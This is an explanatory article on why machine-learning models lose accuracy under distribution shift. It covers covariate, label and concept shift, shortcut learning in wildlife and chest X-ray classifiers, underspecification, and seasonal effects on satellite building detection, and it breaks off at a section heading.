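# Why Machine-Learning Models Lose Performance When Moved to a New Context

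## What changes when a trained model is moved

Distribution shift, or "context mismatch" in everyday language, is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. The difference may come from a new season, a new camera, another hospital's patients or a software update. A model can lose much of its accuracy on the day of the change, even though the model itself is the same. This happens because of how developers build models and what their test scores measure.

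### What a test score measures

A supervised model is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Developers gather examples, each of which pairs an input x (say, a photograph) with the right answer y, the label (say, "deer"). A training program then adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the average error, which measures how far the function's outputs are from the labels. The developers want a low average error over the entire population the examples came from. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that they typically cannot obtain an entire population, so they use the average error on the training examples instead.

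That average is no good for judging the result, because a flexible model can simply memorise its examples. Developers therefore set some labelled examples aside before training and score the finished model on those. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out what this held-out score means. On n held-out examples, the error of a model f is

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

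where ℓ scores a single answer, for instance 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. This is an estimate of

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

which is the average error over an unlimited supply of new cases (X, Y) from one fixed probability distribution, meaning one fixed set of frequencies with which each combination of input and label turns up. The estimate is sound if nobody used the held-out examples to build the model, if they are independent draws from that single distribution, and if there are enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice.

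Models lose performance in a new context mostly because the data no longer come from the distribution they were trained on. Training has no built-in way to separate causes from coincidences, and the model learns to use whatever correlates with the label. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, point out that this is harmless for testing when the training and test data share a distribution. Every correlation in the training data then reappears in the test data with the same characteristics, so the score is accurate whether or not the correlations are causal. They also call it a truism that moving models from research into production is hard because production data often don't share the training distribution.

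Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The startup had blood from patients but struggled to recruit healthy older men, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, even on held-out samples from the same pool, but much of the difference it detected would have been between older men and young people.

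A held-out score estimates how well a model will perform on more data from the same source. Estimating its performance elsewhere requires a separate test. *CFC26* (2026), a benchmark for counting fish in sonar recordings, includes both kinds. One set-up measures in-distribution accuracy by training and testing on the same rivers. The other measures out-of-distribution accuracy by testing only on rivers left out of training, which simulates a model's first use at a new river. A method that does well on the familiar rivers and badly on the new ones has fitted its training locations without learning to count fish elsewhere.

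The order in which models rank on one dataset largely holds on others, but their accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. A developer can therefore often trust a test to pick the better of two image classifiers but still have little idea how well it will do at a new site. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) concludes that a performance claim should include the conditions of use, so "88% accurate" is incomplete without stating where and on whom.

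For chatbots, even defining the shared distribution is hard. Sculley and colleagues argue that there are so many possible prompts that checking whether two sets of prompts follow the same distribution is close to meaningless, and each reply also depends on the ones before it.

### Source domain, target domain and transfer learning

A model is trained under one set of conditions, the source domain, and moved to another, the target domain. *A Survey on Transfer Learning* (Pan and Yang, 2010) defines a domain more precisely as a feature space (what the inputs can be) and a distribution P(x) over it (how often each input occurs). It defines a task as a set of labels and the relation P(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. Transfer learning uses knowledge from a source domain and source task to improve learning on a target task in a target domain, where the domains, the tasks, or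 both differ.

Pan and Yang give indoor positioning as an example. A model can work out where a phone is in a building from the strength of nearby WiFi signals, once somebody has labelled readings at each location, which is expensive. But signal strength varies with the time and the device, so a model trained on readings from one phone or period loses accuracy on another. Transfer learning is an attempt to reuse the old readings so that most of the labelling doesn't have to be repeated. Pan and Yang also warned that when the original and new contexts have little in common, transferring knowledge can make performance worse, which they call negative transfer.

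Installing a model at a new site without further training is not transfer learning in this sense, though the gap between the domains is the same. Transfer today usually means pretraining a model on a large general dataset and then fine-tuning it on a smaller one, which can reduce or increase the performance loss caused by that gap.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Pₛ denotes probabilities in the source domain and Pₜ those in the target domain. Distribution shift means that Pₛ(x, y) ≠ Pₜ(x, y). In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found that researchers had used the same name for different things and different names for the same thing. They sorted the cases by which part of the distribution changes.

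In covariate shift the inputs change and the right answers do not:

Pₛ(x) ≠ Pₜ(x), while Pₛ(y|x) = Pₜ(y|x)

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same in the dark, but the brightness and contrast are unlike anything in the training set. This change would not affect a model that had learned the right answer for every possible input, but real models tend to be reliable only on the kinds of input they saw many examples of in training.

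In label shift the classes change in frequency while each class looks the same as before:

Pₛ(y) ≠ Pₜ(y), while Pₛ(x|y) = Pₜ(x|y)

When a disease becomes more common, the same symptom can point to a different diagnosis. Suppose that 90% of people with flu have a fever, and 10% of people without flu have one. In a month when 5% of a clinic's patients have flu, a patient with a fever has about a 32% chance of having flu. When 30% of patients have flu, that chance rises to about 79%. The symptoms of flu are the same in both months, but the more likely diagnosis for a feverish patient changes from no flu to flu. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) = P(x|y)P(y)/P(x), so changing P(y) generally changes P(y|x) as well. A model trained only on data from the first month would therefore keep predicting no flu for feverish patients in the second.

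In concept shift the right answer for the same input changes:

Pₛ(y|x) ≠ Pₜ(y|x), while, in the pure case, Pₛ(x) = Pₜ(x)

The correct label for the same input can change when a model is moved. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of soft drinks, which have different names in different parts of the United States. A system that labels pictures of cans with the everyday local name would therefore need to give different answers in different regions. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness similarly change over time. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered this the hardest of these shifts. More careful training would not have prevented the problem, because the old labels were correct in their original context.

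The direction of cause and effect helps to distinguish covariate shift from label shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems where the inputs determine the label, and label shift for problems where the label produces the inputs. In card fraud, for example, a user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, whereas a disease produces symptoms. Many later writers use the terms less strictly, and a real move can combine several changes. A hospital that buys a model from another hospital may have a different scanner, older patients and its own habits of diagnosis. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought it so hard to handle changes in both P(x) and P(y|x) that they called such problems impossible to solve. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are too narrow for common adaptation problems,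 and analyses a form of shift that includes both.

Some assumption about the change is unavoidable. Dive into Deep Learning describes a case in which all the "cat" and "dog" labels are swapped but the pictures stay the same. No method could tell from the pictures alone whether the labels had been swapped.

### One model at two sites

Take a classifier that is right on 95% of day images and 60% of night images. Its developers test it at a site where 80% of the images come from the daytime:

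0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 76% + 12% = 88%

They then install the same file at a second site, where the animals are mostly nocturnal and 80% of the images come from the night:

0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 60% = 19% + 48% = 67%

Accuracy has dropped by 21 points even though the model's parameters haven't changed. Day and night images are each as difficult as before, and only their proportions have changed. This is the simplest form of covariate shift. If d is the share of day images, accuracy is 60 + 35d percent, so moving the model to a site with only day images would raise its accuracy above the original test score.

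If the 88% came from 1,000 test images, the usual 95% margin of error is about two points either way, so the true figure for the first site is probably between 86% and 90%. The margin accounts only for chance variation in which of that site's images were tested. Testing on 100,000 of them would narrow it but would not help a buyer predict the 67%.

If the developers had recorded accuracy separately for day and night images, they could have predicted the 67% overall accuracy from the second site's mix of the two. This calculation works only if night images look alike at both sites. If the second site uses a different infrared flash, night accuracy may fall below 60%, and the developers could not predict that drop from the original test.

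### Sudden steps and slow drift

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, describe a change in a stream of data by the point where it starts, the point where it ends, and its width, which is the distance between them. An abrupt change has width zero: one case comes from the old distribution and the next from the new. In a gradual change the two overlap for a while, with more and more cases from the new one. In an incremental change a single distribution creeps along with no clear before and after. (Research on data streams calls all of this "concept drift". Cerqueira and colleagues use the phrase for any change in the distribution, while *When to Retrain* (2026) keeps it for changes in P(y|x), which is concept shift in the sense above.)

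Installing a model at a new site, fitting a new camera or switching to new software can instantly change the model's inputs, even if the world has not changed. The animals at the new site, for example, may have been nocturnal for millennia. Events can also cause sudden changes, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists the COVID-19 pandemic's effect on shoppers, equipment failure and unforeseen weather. Other changes are slower. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of wear on traffic-camera lenses, and *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) describes fraudsters who adjust their methods over months. A distribution can also alternate between two states, because seasons and weekends recur.

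If a manufacturer sends an update to its cameras over six weeks, each camera changes abruptly, but the average across the fleet changes gradually. A model that nobody updates between retrainings, the static case in *When to Retrain*, cannot recover by itself from either kind of change.

Sometimes deploying the model causes the change. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical lender whose model has learned to associate Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender starts using footwear to decide who gets a loan, applicants realize this and all wear Oxfords, without becoming any more creditworthy.

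### Why the loss can go unnoticed

A conventional program often crashes on input it cannot handle, but a classifier returns one of its labels for any input in the right format, even one unlike anything in its training data. Hodge and colleagues mention a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit. The system reads a warm day of 30 degrees as just below freezing, and no error message appears because 30 is a valid Fahrenheit temperature. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that models' estimates of their own uncertainty can also fail under shift, so a model may assign high probabilities to wrong answers.

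The direct way to detect a loss of performance is to compare the model's answers with the true outcomes, or labels, but these often arrive late. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system in Britain, where women attend screening every three years, and followed the women for 39 months to establish which of them had cancer. In lending, some outcomes are never known, since a bank does not find out whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid. Cerqueira and colleagues call performance monitoring impractical when labels are slow to arrive. Shifts in the inputs can still be detected without labels, but a change in P(y|x) typically cannot.

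When the correct answers arrive late, it is also hard to tell a sudden loss of performance from a gradual one. If a model scored 88% in January and 67% in December, with no measurements in between, its performance could have dropped suddenly in June or declined steadily all year. The repair depends on which happened, because someone can look up what changed on the day of a sudden drop, while a gradual decline is a reason to retest the model regularly.

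Kelly and colleagues ran into this problem in the mammography trial. They used data from 2016 to set the system's threshold, the score above which it recalls a woman for further tests. In 2023 they ran the system at two London screening services without letting it affect care. In roughly the first two weeks it recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, both above target and above the 6.5% recalled in the retrospective test across five services. The system still ranked cancers above healthy cases as well as before, with an area under the curve of 0.98 in both periods (1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance). But the threshold was now too low, and after the researchers raised it the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

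The trial's first two weeks exposed whatever had changed in the seven years between the data used to set the threshold and the first live case. The failure would have been visible from the first day, but some of the changes behind it may have happened abruptly years earlier. In the retrospective data, the system recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer model of one manufacturer's machine, compared with 6.3% for the older model. If a service replaced its machines between 2016 and 2023, the share of women the system would recall could have jumped on the day of the replacement.

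## Cues that hold only in the training context

In the two-site example, accuracy fell only because the mix of day and night images changed. Accuracy can fall much further after a move if the model has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in other contexts. For instance, grass predicts cows in photographs of farmland.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups decision rules by the data they work on. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on held-out ones. A shortcut works on both but fails on data from a different domain, where the intended rule still works.

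### How training picks up a shortcut

Suppose a model has to tell cows from deer using two cues, the animal's shape and the background. Shape indicates the correct species in 80% of images at every site, since many animals are blurred or half hidden. Background (grass for cows, trees for deer) does so in 95% of the training images, but in only 30% of images at a new site where the cows graze under trees. The two species are equally common, and within each species the cues are independent.

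Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, adds the cues up:

score = w₁ × shape + w₂ × background

Each cue is +1 if it points to a cow and −1 if it points to a deer. The score is the log-odds of a cow, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a cow to the probability of a deer. The model outputs "cow" when the score is positive.

Training starts with both weights at zero, which gives every image a probability of 50%. The first step moves each weight in proportion to how much more often its cue is right than wrong. That margin is 60 points for shape (80% minus 20%) and 90 points for the background, so the background's weight grows one and a half times as fast. Images that the model already classifies confidently contribute less and less to later steps, and the weights settle at

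w₁ = ln(0.80 / 0.20) ≈ 1.39

w₂ = ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94

Because 2.94 is larger than 1.39, the model follows the background whenever the two cues disagree. Its accuracy is therefore 95% on held-out images from the training site and 30% at the new site. A model that used only shape would score 80% at both sites, which is 15 points lower at the training site and 50 points higher at the new one.

The model's probabilities also become inaccurate at the new site. When the cues conflict, the model assigns a probability of about 83% to the label suggested by the background. That figure is accurate at the training site, but at the new site the label is correct in only about 10% of such cases. The cues also conflict more often there, in 62% of images, compared with 23% at the training site. More images from the training site would not help, since the model already has the best weights for that site.

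For whole images this is covariate shift, because the correct label for a cow under trees is still "cow". But for a model that uses only these two cues, the most likely label for the same pair of cues has changed, which looks like concept shift.

The model relied on the background here because it was the more accurate cue, but models can also rely on a cue because it is easier to learn. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. Shape, size and location would each have separated the two classes. The network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the objects. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut, so the cue a model learns also depends on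 its architecture.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a two-layer network can learn a shortcut instead of the real rule. In their data, the true label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input predicts it alone, while a third input matches the label on almost every example. The weights on the third input grow exponentially fast. Once the network is confident about the examples where that input is right, those examples contribute little to further training, and the weights for the real rule stay small. The trained network is right on almost all examples where the third input matches the label and wrong on almost all the others. This happens even with enough examples for the network to have learned the real rule if the shortcut had been absent.

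The proof covers only shortcuts whose exceptions become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. For weaker correlations, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule too, without forgetting the shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) is more optimistic about networks with separate parts for separate features. It finds that training them on the full dataset at every step favours shortcuts, while training on small random batches, as developers usually do, favours features that are always correct. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network also learned from random batches, though their proof requires large ones. Theory doesn't yet establish when ordinary training will end in a shortcut, so the evidence that it often does comes from experiments.

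### Shortcuts in wildlife photographs and chest X-rays

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 motion-triggered cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on images from ten locations, then tested it on images taken on other days at those locations and on images from nine new locations. It misclassified 19% of the animal images from the training locations and 41% of those from the new ones. The two test sets had a similar overall mix of species, so species frequencies probably don't explain the difference.

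The background is a likely cue, since a fixed camera photographs the same bushes every time. When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% at the training locations and 20% at new ones, which halved the gap from 22 points to about 11. A crop keeps some of the background, along with the camera's angle and lighting, so this comparison cannot isolate the cue responsible. More images from the same places helped little. Accuracy on crops from new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images and 83.4% with all of them.

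Some losses at new sites are not caused by shortcuts. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, attributed the sometimes catastrophic losses in new regions to both new backgrounds and unseen species. A classifier cannot name a species it has no label for, whatever cues it has learned.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) came closer to isolating a cause in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

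Much of the 0.931 AUC did not require any knowledge of pneumonia. Ranking the patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A second network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most other regions were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

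Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.899 at the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The rise at the two hospitals is well established, but the fall in Indiana is less certain because the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. With the original data, three of the study's five comparisons between familiar and outside hospitals showed a significant loss.

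A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when several research groups took all their COVID-positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources separated the classes perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model and trained another on a dataset whose positive and negative images came from the same region of Spain. Each model had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from its own dataset, but when each was tested on the other's dataset, the AUCs were 0.76 and 0.70. Since chance is 0.5, both models, including the one trained on images from a single region, lost roughly half or more of their advantage over guessing.

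The researchers also tested other explanations. Simpler models showed the same gap. The gap also appeared when an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, which makes concept shift an unlikely cause. The researchers then swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. On the negative image, the model's probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Only a few of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect.

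Removing a suspected shortcut is another way to test it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a model trained to ignore whether the X-ray beam had passed through the patient from the front or the back. This model did better at outside hospitals than a standard one.

A model can score well at another hospital without having learned to recognise the disease, because some shortcuts can work there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positions differed between COVID-19-positive and COVID-19-negative images in a similar way in both of their datasets, and that networks could recognise a patient's sex in either. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of COVID-19.

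Better data collection can remove particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early open dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals curated. A check like this covers only the cues that someone thought to test.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In the cow and deer example, the training data favoured the background, so any well-trained model of that kind would have ended up with the same weights. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that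 set the starting weights, then determine which model the developers get.

One example is a standard epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Case counts from this period can be used to estimate this difference, but not β or D separately. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a D of 5. Both fit the early case counts equally well, however much data is collected, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak and the second about 15%.

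D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of one network that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On the standard test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Underspecification accounts for the wider spread on the pixelated images but not for the average drop of 56 points, which the developers would have faced whichever copy they chose.

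The researchers also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random starting values used for fine-tuning. The models' AUCs varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A hospital that uses the fifth type could therefore find that a model's probabilities had changed after routine retraining, even though its test score was the same.

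Picking the model with the best test score helps little when a cue holds only in the training context. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic models for predicting eye pressure, all with similar accuracy on British test data. The rank correlation between their performance on that group and on a "non-British" group was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The finding that model rankings largely carry over between datasets probably applies better to models with clearly different scores than to near-ties like these.

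### Cattle sensors one year later

Shortcuts also occur with data other than images and in models other than large neural networks. Uka, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *When Multi-Sensor Fusion Fails to Generalize*, studied models that classify whether a cow is lying or standing. Changes in lying time can be a sign of lameness or heat stress. The researchers followed a beef herd on pasture in Brandenburg, Germany, where observers recorded each animal's posture minute by minute.

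The models could use three sources of data. A collar measured movement and distance walked. A bolus, a sensor inside the cow's stomach, recorded temperature and rumination. A nearby weather station measured conditions such as air temperature, humidity, wind and sunshine. The bolus and weather data seemed likely to help, since cows often ruminate lying down and stand more in the heat. The 2024 data covered 106 animals on nine days, and the main results use the 72 that had a bolus. The main model was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

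Cows were standing in about 80% of the observations, so a model could reach about 80% accuracy by always predicting "standing". Uka and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for lying and standing, which counts both postures equally. The F1 score for a posture is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For lying, precision is the share of "lying" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of lying minutes that the model detects.

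The models were tested in four ways and scored by macro-F1. The first test split the 2024 observations at random, so minutes from the same animal appeared in both the training and test data. The second held out 20% of the animals for testing and pooled their minutes. The third, leave-one-animal-out, trained on all the animals but one, tested on that one, repeated this for every animal and averaged the scores. The fourth trained on the 2024 data and tested on 43 new animals in 2025, again averaging over animals.

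| Test | Collar only | Collar and weather | Collar and bolus | All sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split, 2024 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Held-out group of animals, 2024 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Leave one animal out, 2024 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| New animals, 2025 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

Near-duplicates probably inflated the 0.99 figure. The researchers carried each bolus reading forward for up to ten minutes and each weather reading for up to fifteen. A random split could therefore put one minute in the training data and the next minute, with identical readings, in the test data.

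Uka and colleagues emphasise the fall from 0.94 to 0.49, but the fairest comparison is 0.89 with 0.49, because both average over animals. Even some of that drop may come from the scoring. The 0.89 matches the average of the two postures' F1 scores (0.96 and 0.81), but the 2025 scores of 0.86 and 0.41 average about 0.64, not 0.49. Animals that showed only one posture might explain the mismatch. Balanced accuracy, the average recall for the two postures, also fell sharply, from 0.93 to 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5.

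The extra sensors improved performance in 2024 and reduced it in 2025, which is consistent with their acting as shortcuts. The collar-only model had the best score across years, at 0.54, but its lead of 0.05 over the model with all sensors is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.2 between animals. Adding the bolus to the collar did the most harm, reducing the F1 score for lying from 0.52 to 0.14 in 2025, while adding the weather data made little difference.

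The researchers also used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction into contributions from each input. Activity readings from the bolus contributed most in both years, even though the predictions were much worse in the second. SHAP shows which inputs a model uses but not why the model fails, so the comparison of models with and without the bolus is stronger evidence.

However, shortcuts in the extra sensors explain only a small part of the loss, because the collar-only model also fell, from 0.83 to 0.54. The movement data had changed between the years too. A classifier could tell 2024 from 2025 with an AUC of 0.69 using movement alone, compared with 0.99 using all the sensors.

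These results come from one herd, over nine days in 2024 and three in 2025, all in summer and before noon, so it is hard to say how far they apply elsewhere. With so few days, the readings can easily match the posture by coincidence. The animals and the year also changed together. The score of 0.89 on unseen animals within 2024 suggests that new animals alone were not the problem, but the 2025 group may have been unusual. Uka and colleagues mention that the postures were harder to separate in the 2025 data, which may explain part of the drop. They describe a test within that year that could have measured this, but give no scores for it.

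### When a shortcut is useful information

Using a shortcut can be the right choice in a stable context, even though the name suggests a mistake. In the cow and deer example, ignoring the background would lower accuracy at the training site by 15 points. If a share m of future images comes from the new site, a model that uses the background has an overall accuracy of 95 − 65m percent, which is better than the 80% from shape alone as long as m is below about 23%.

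In a 2021 interview with the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave said that a model might detect from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and predict a higher risk of COVID-19. He called this shortcut "not wrong per se", but unexpected and not transparent. A doctor who has already considered the patient's age could end up counting it twice.

A shortcut's usefulness also depends on the decision the model informs. When Zech and colleagues ranked patients from Mount Sinai and NIH together, information about the hospital raised the AUC of a model trained on both to 0.931. But doctors choose between patients in their own hospital, where the shortcut brought almost no benefit. Within Mount Sinai the combined model scored 0.805, compared with 0.802 for a model trained only there, and within NIH it scored 0.733, compared with 0.750 for one trained only at NIH.

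A cue can hold at every hospital and still be useless for diagnosis. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest drain. Drains are common in X-rays labelled as showing the condition, so a model may learn to detect the drain. It would find patients whom doctors have already treated and could miss those not yet diagnosed.

A shortcut is therefore easiest to justify when the cue is available before the decision, helps with that decision and is likely to last. It is hard to be sure a cue will last, even within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41% of these X-rays, compared with 33% in the emergency department), so the make of the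 machine helped predict pneumonia. It would stop helping if the hospital bought the same machines for both. Zech and colleagues discovered the difference in machines only when they looked through the images by hand. Without that check, nobody would have known to retest the model when the hospital bought a new machine.

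## Changes of season, weather and time of day

A model can lose performance when the season, weather or time of day changes, even if it is still used in the same place. The inputs from a fixed camera or a satellite change with these conditions, and some of the changes are predictable. A developer who collects all the training data in one summer may not discover until autumn that the model relies on a shortcut that works only in summer.

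### What a season changes in the data

A roof in central Poland reflects roughly the same light in March, July and October, but the light reflected by the trees around it changes. Leaves reflect near-infrared light strongly, so a deciduous forest contrasts with a roof much more in July than in March. Romaszewski, Drejer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* that this contrast makes buildings easier to find in summer satellite images.

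Shadows also change with the height of the sun. In late morning, when the satellite passes over Warsaw, a building 20 metres tall casts a shadow about 12 metres long at midsummer and about 80 metres long at midwinter. With 10-metre pixels, the shadow grows from about one pixel to eight. Snow changes the brightness of whatever it covers, and it may stay on the ground after melting off heated roofs.

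Seasons also change which objects are in the picture. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) follows 546 wildlife cameras at fixed sites and tests models on successive periods. Both the mix of species and the backgrounds changed markedly from one period to the next, so even a fixed camera can produce label shift and covariate shift together.

The time of year only roughly predicts how a place looks. *TimeSpot* (2026) asked models that take both images and text to name the season in a photograph. Several were right on more than 70% of summer photographs, which share a high sun, short shadows and rich green foliage. For spring and winter, accuracy was typically between 35% and 60%. Snow cover varies, and a mild winter can have the colours of autumn. A model trained on images from one winter may therefore perform poorly on images from the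 next.

### Recurring and one-way changes

Seasons recur, so a developer can collect examples of each one within a year. Other changes, such as a warming climate, produce data unlike any seen before. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) asked whether developers can use recurring changes to prepare for new ones.

In one study, researchers trained up to 200 designs of a small neural network to predict monthly rainfall from temperature, air pressure patterns and moisture. They trained one copy of each design on the cooler season and tested it on the warmer one. They trained another copy on 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025. In three of the four regions studied, the designs that performed better after the change of season also performed better after the 40 years of climate change. The link was unreliable where the climate signal was weak compared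 with the seasonal one. A seasonal test can therefore help to choose between designs, but it does not predict how large the error will be decades later.

Seasonal conditions also recur only approximately. A given December day may have snow in one year but not in another, and the cattle-posture models described earlier failed when moved from one summer to the next.

### Twelve building detectors over Warsaw

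Romaszewski and colleagues measured how season affects networks trained to mark buildings in satellite images, a task where the right answer hardly changes. The images came from Sentinel-2, a group of European satellites that photograph the same places every few days. For each of 65 dates with little cloud between April 2019 and July 2025, they trained a separate model on about 1,500 square kilometres in and around Warsaw and tested it on neighbouring land. They then took the best model for each calendar month and tested all twelve on images from all 65 dates, in eight further areas that ranged from the city centre to scattered farms.

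The labels came from Poland's official map database. Within the test areas, the researchers left out any spot where a building had appeared, changed or disappeared during the study. The correct labels were therefore the same on every date, which makes this a clean case of covariate shift.

The main score was intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of building pixels the model marks, FP the number of other pixels it marks, and FN the number of building pixels it misses. Suppose an area has 100 building pixels and the model marks 100 pixels. If 60 are correct, the IoU is 60 / (60 + 40 + 40), or 0.43. If 30 are correct, it is 0.18, and if 20 are correct, it is 0.11. Pixels correctly left blank do not count, so a model cannot score well on farmland by marking nothing. Even good models get modest scores here because many buildings are about the size of a pixel.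 In one image the researchers examined closely, about 30% of the errors lay within one pixel of a building's edge.

When the researchers selected the twelve models, these looked almost interchangeable. Their validation IoU, on the neighbouring ground, ranged only from 0.40 to 0.43. (These figures are for images corrected for haze and other effects of the atmosphere. Uncorrected images gave similar results.) The differences appeared on other dates:

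- Any model from May to August had a median IoU between 0.39 and 0.44 on images from any of those four months.
- The February and March models were less accurate but fairly steady, mostly between 0.32 and 0.41 on images from February to October.
- The December model fell from 0.422 in validation to a median of 0.174 on December images. It scored 0.19 on January images and only 0.09 to 0.13 on those from almost every other month.

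The December model was trained on a single image, taken on 25 December 2021 with snow on the ground. Romaszewski and colleagues suggest that the snow sharpened the contrast between buildings and their surroundings. That would explain both the good validation score and the sharp drop in performance, since only half of the December images had snow. Selecting the model with the best validation score probably contributed to the drop, because it favoured a cue that worked on one snowy day.

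The December model scored 0.422 in validation, about the same as the August model in its own validation (0.425). This is also evidence that a winter image can contain enough information to find buildings. However, the December model failed to transfer from one winter day to another. This conclusion rests on one training image and four December dates, and the researchers did not run experiments to separate the effects of snow, shadow and bare trees.

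A model moved to another city lost far less performance than the December model did over the same streets in July. Romaszewski and colleagues report an IoU of 0.468 in Wrocław, which is about 300 kilometres away and has milder winters. This was a single check, and the score depends heavily on the kind of buildings. In Warsaw, the median was between 0.49 and 0.53 in industrial and dense districts but between 0.28 and 0.34 in suburbs and villages.

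As a remedy, they trained one model, the Collective Summer Model, on four images, one each from May, June, July and August. On four other images from those months, it matched the single-month models and sometimes slightly beat them. For winter, they recommend training on a composite of several dates, such as the median value of each pixel, which removes snow present on only a few of those dates. Another option is to combine models trained on different days. They did not test either winter remedy, and the summer test covered months in which single-month models already worked well. Training on a composite may also create a new mismatch if the model is then used on single images.

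A mapping agency can avoid this problem more easily when mapping buildings, because it can wait for summer images, while a car has to drive in whatever conditions it meets.

### Hard conditions and unfamiliar conditions

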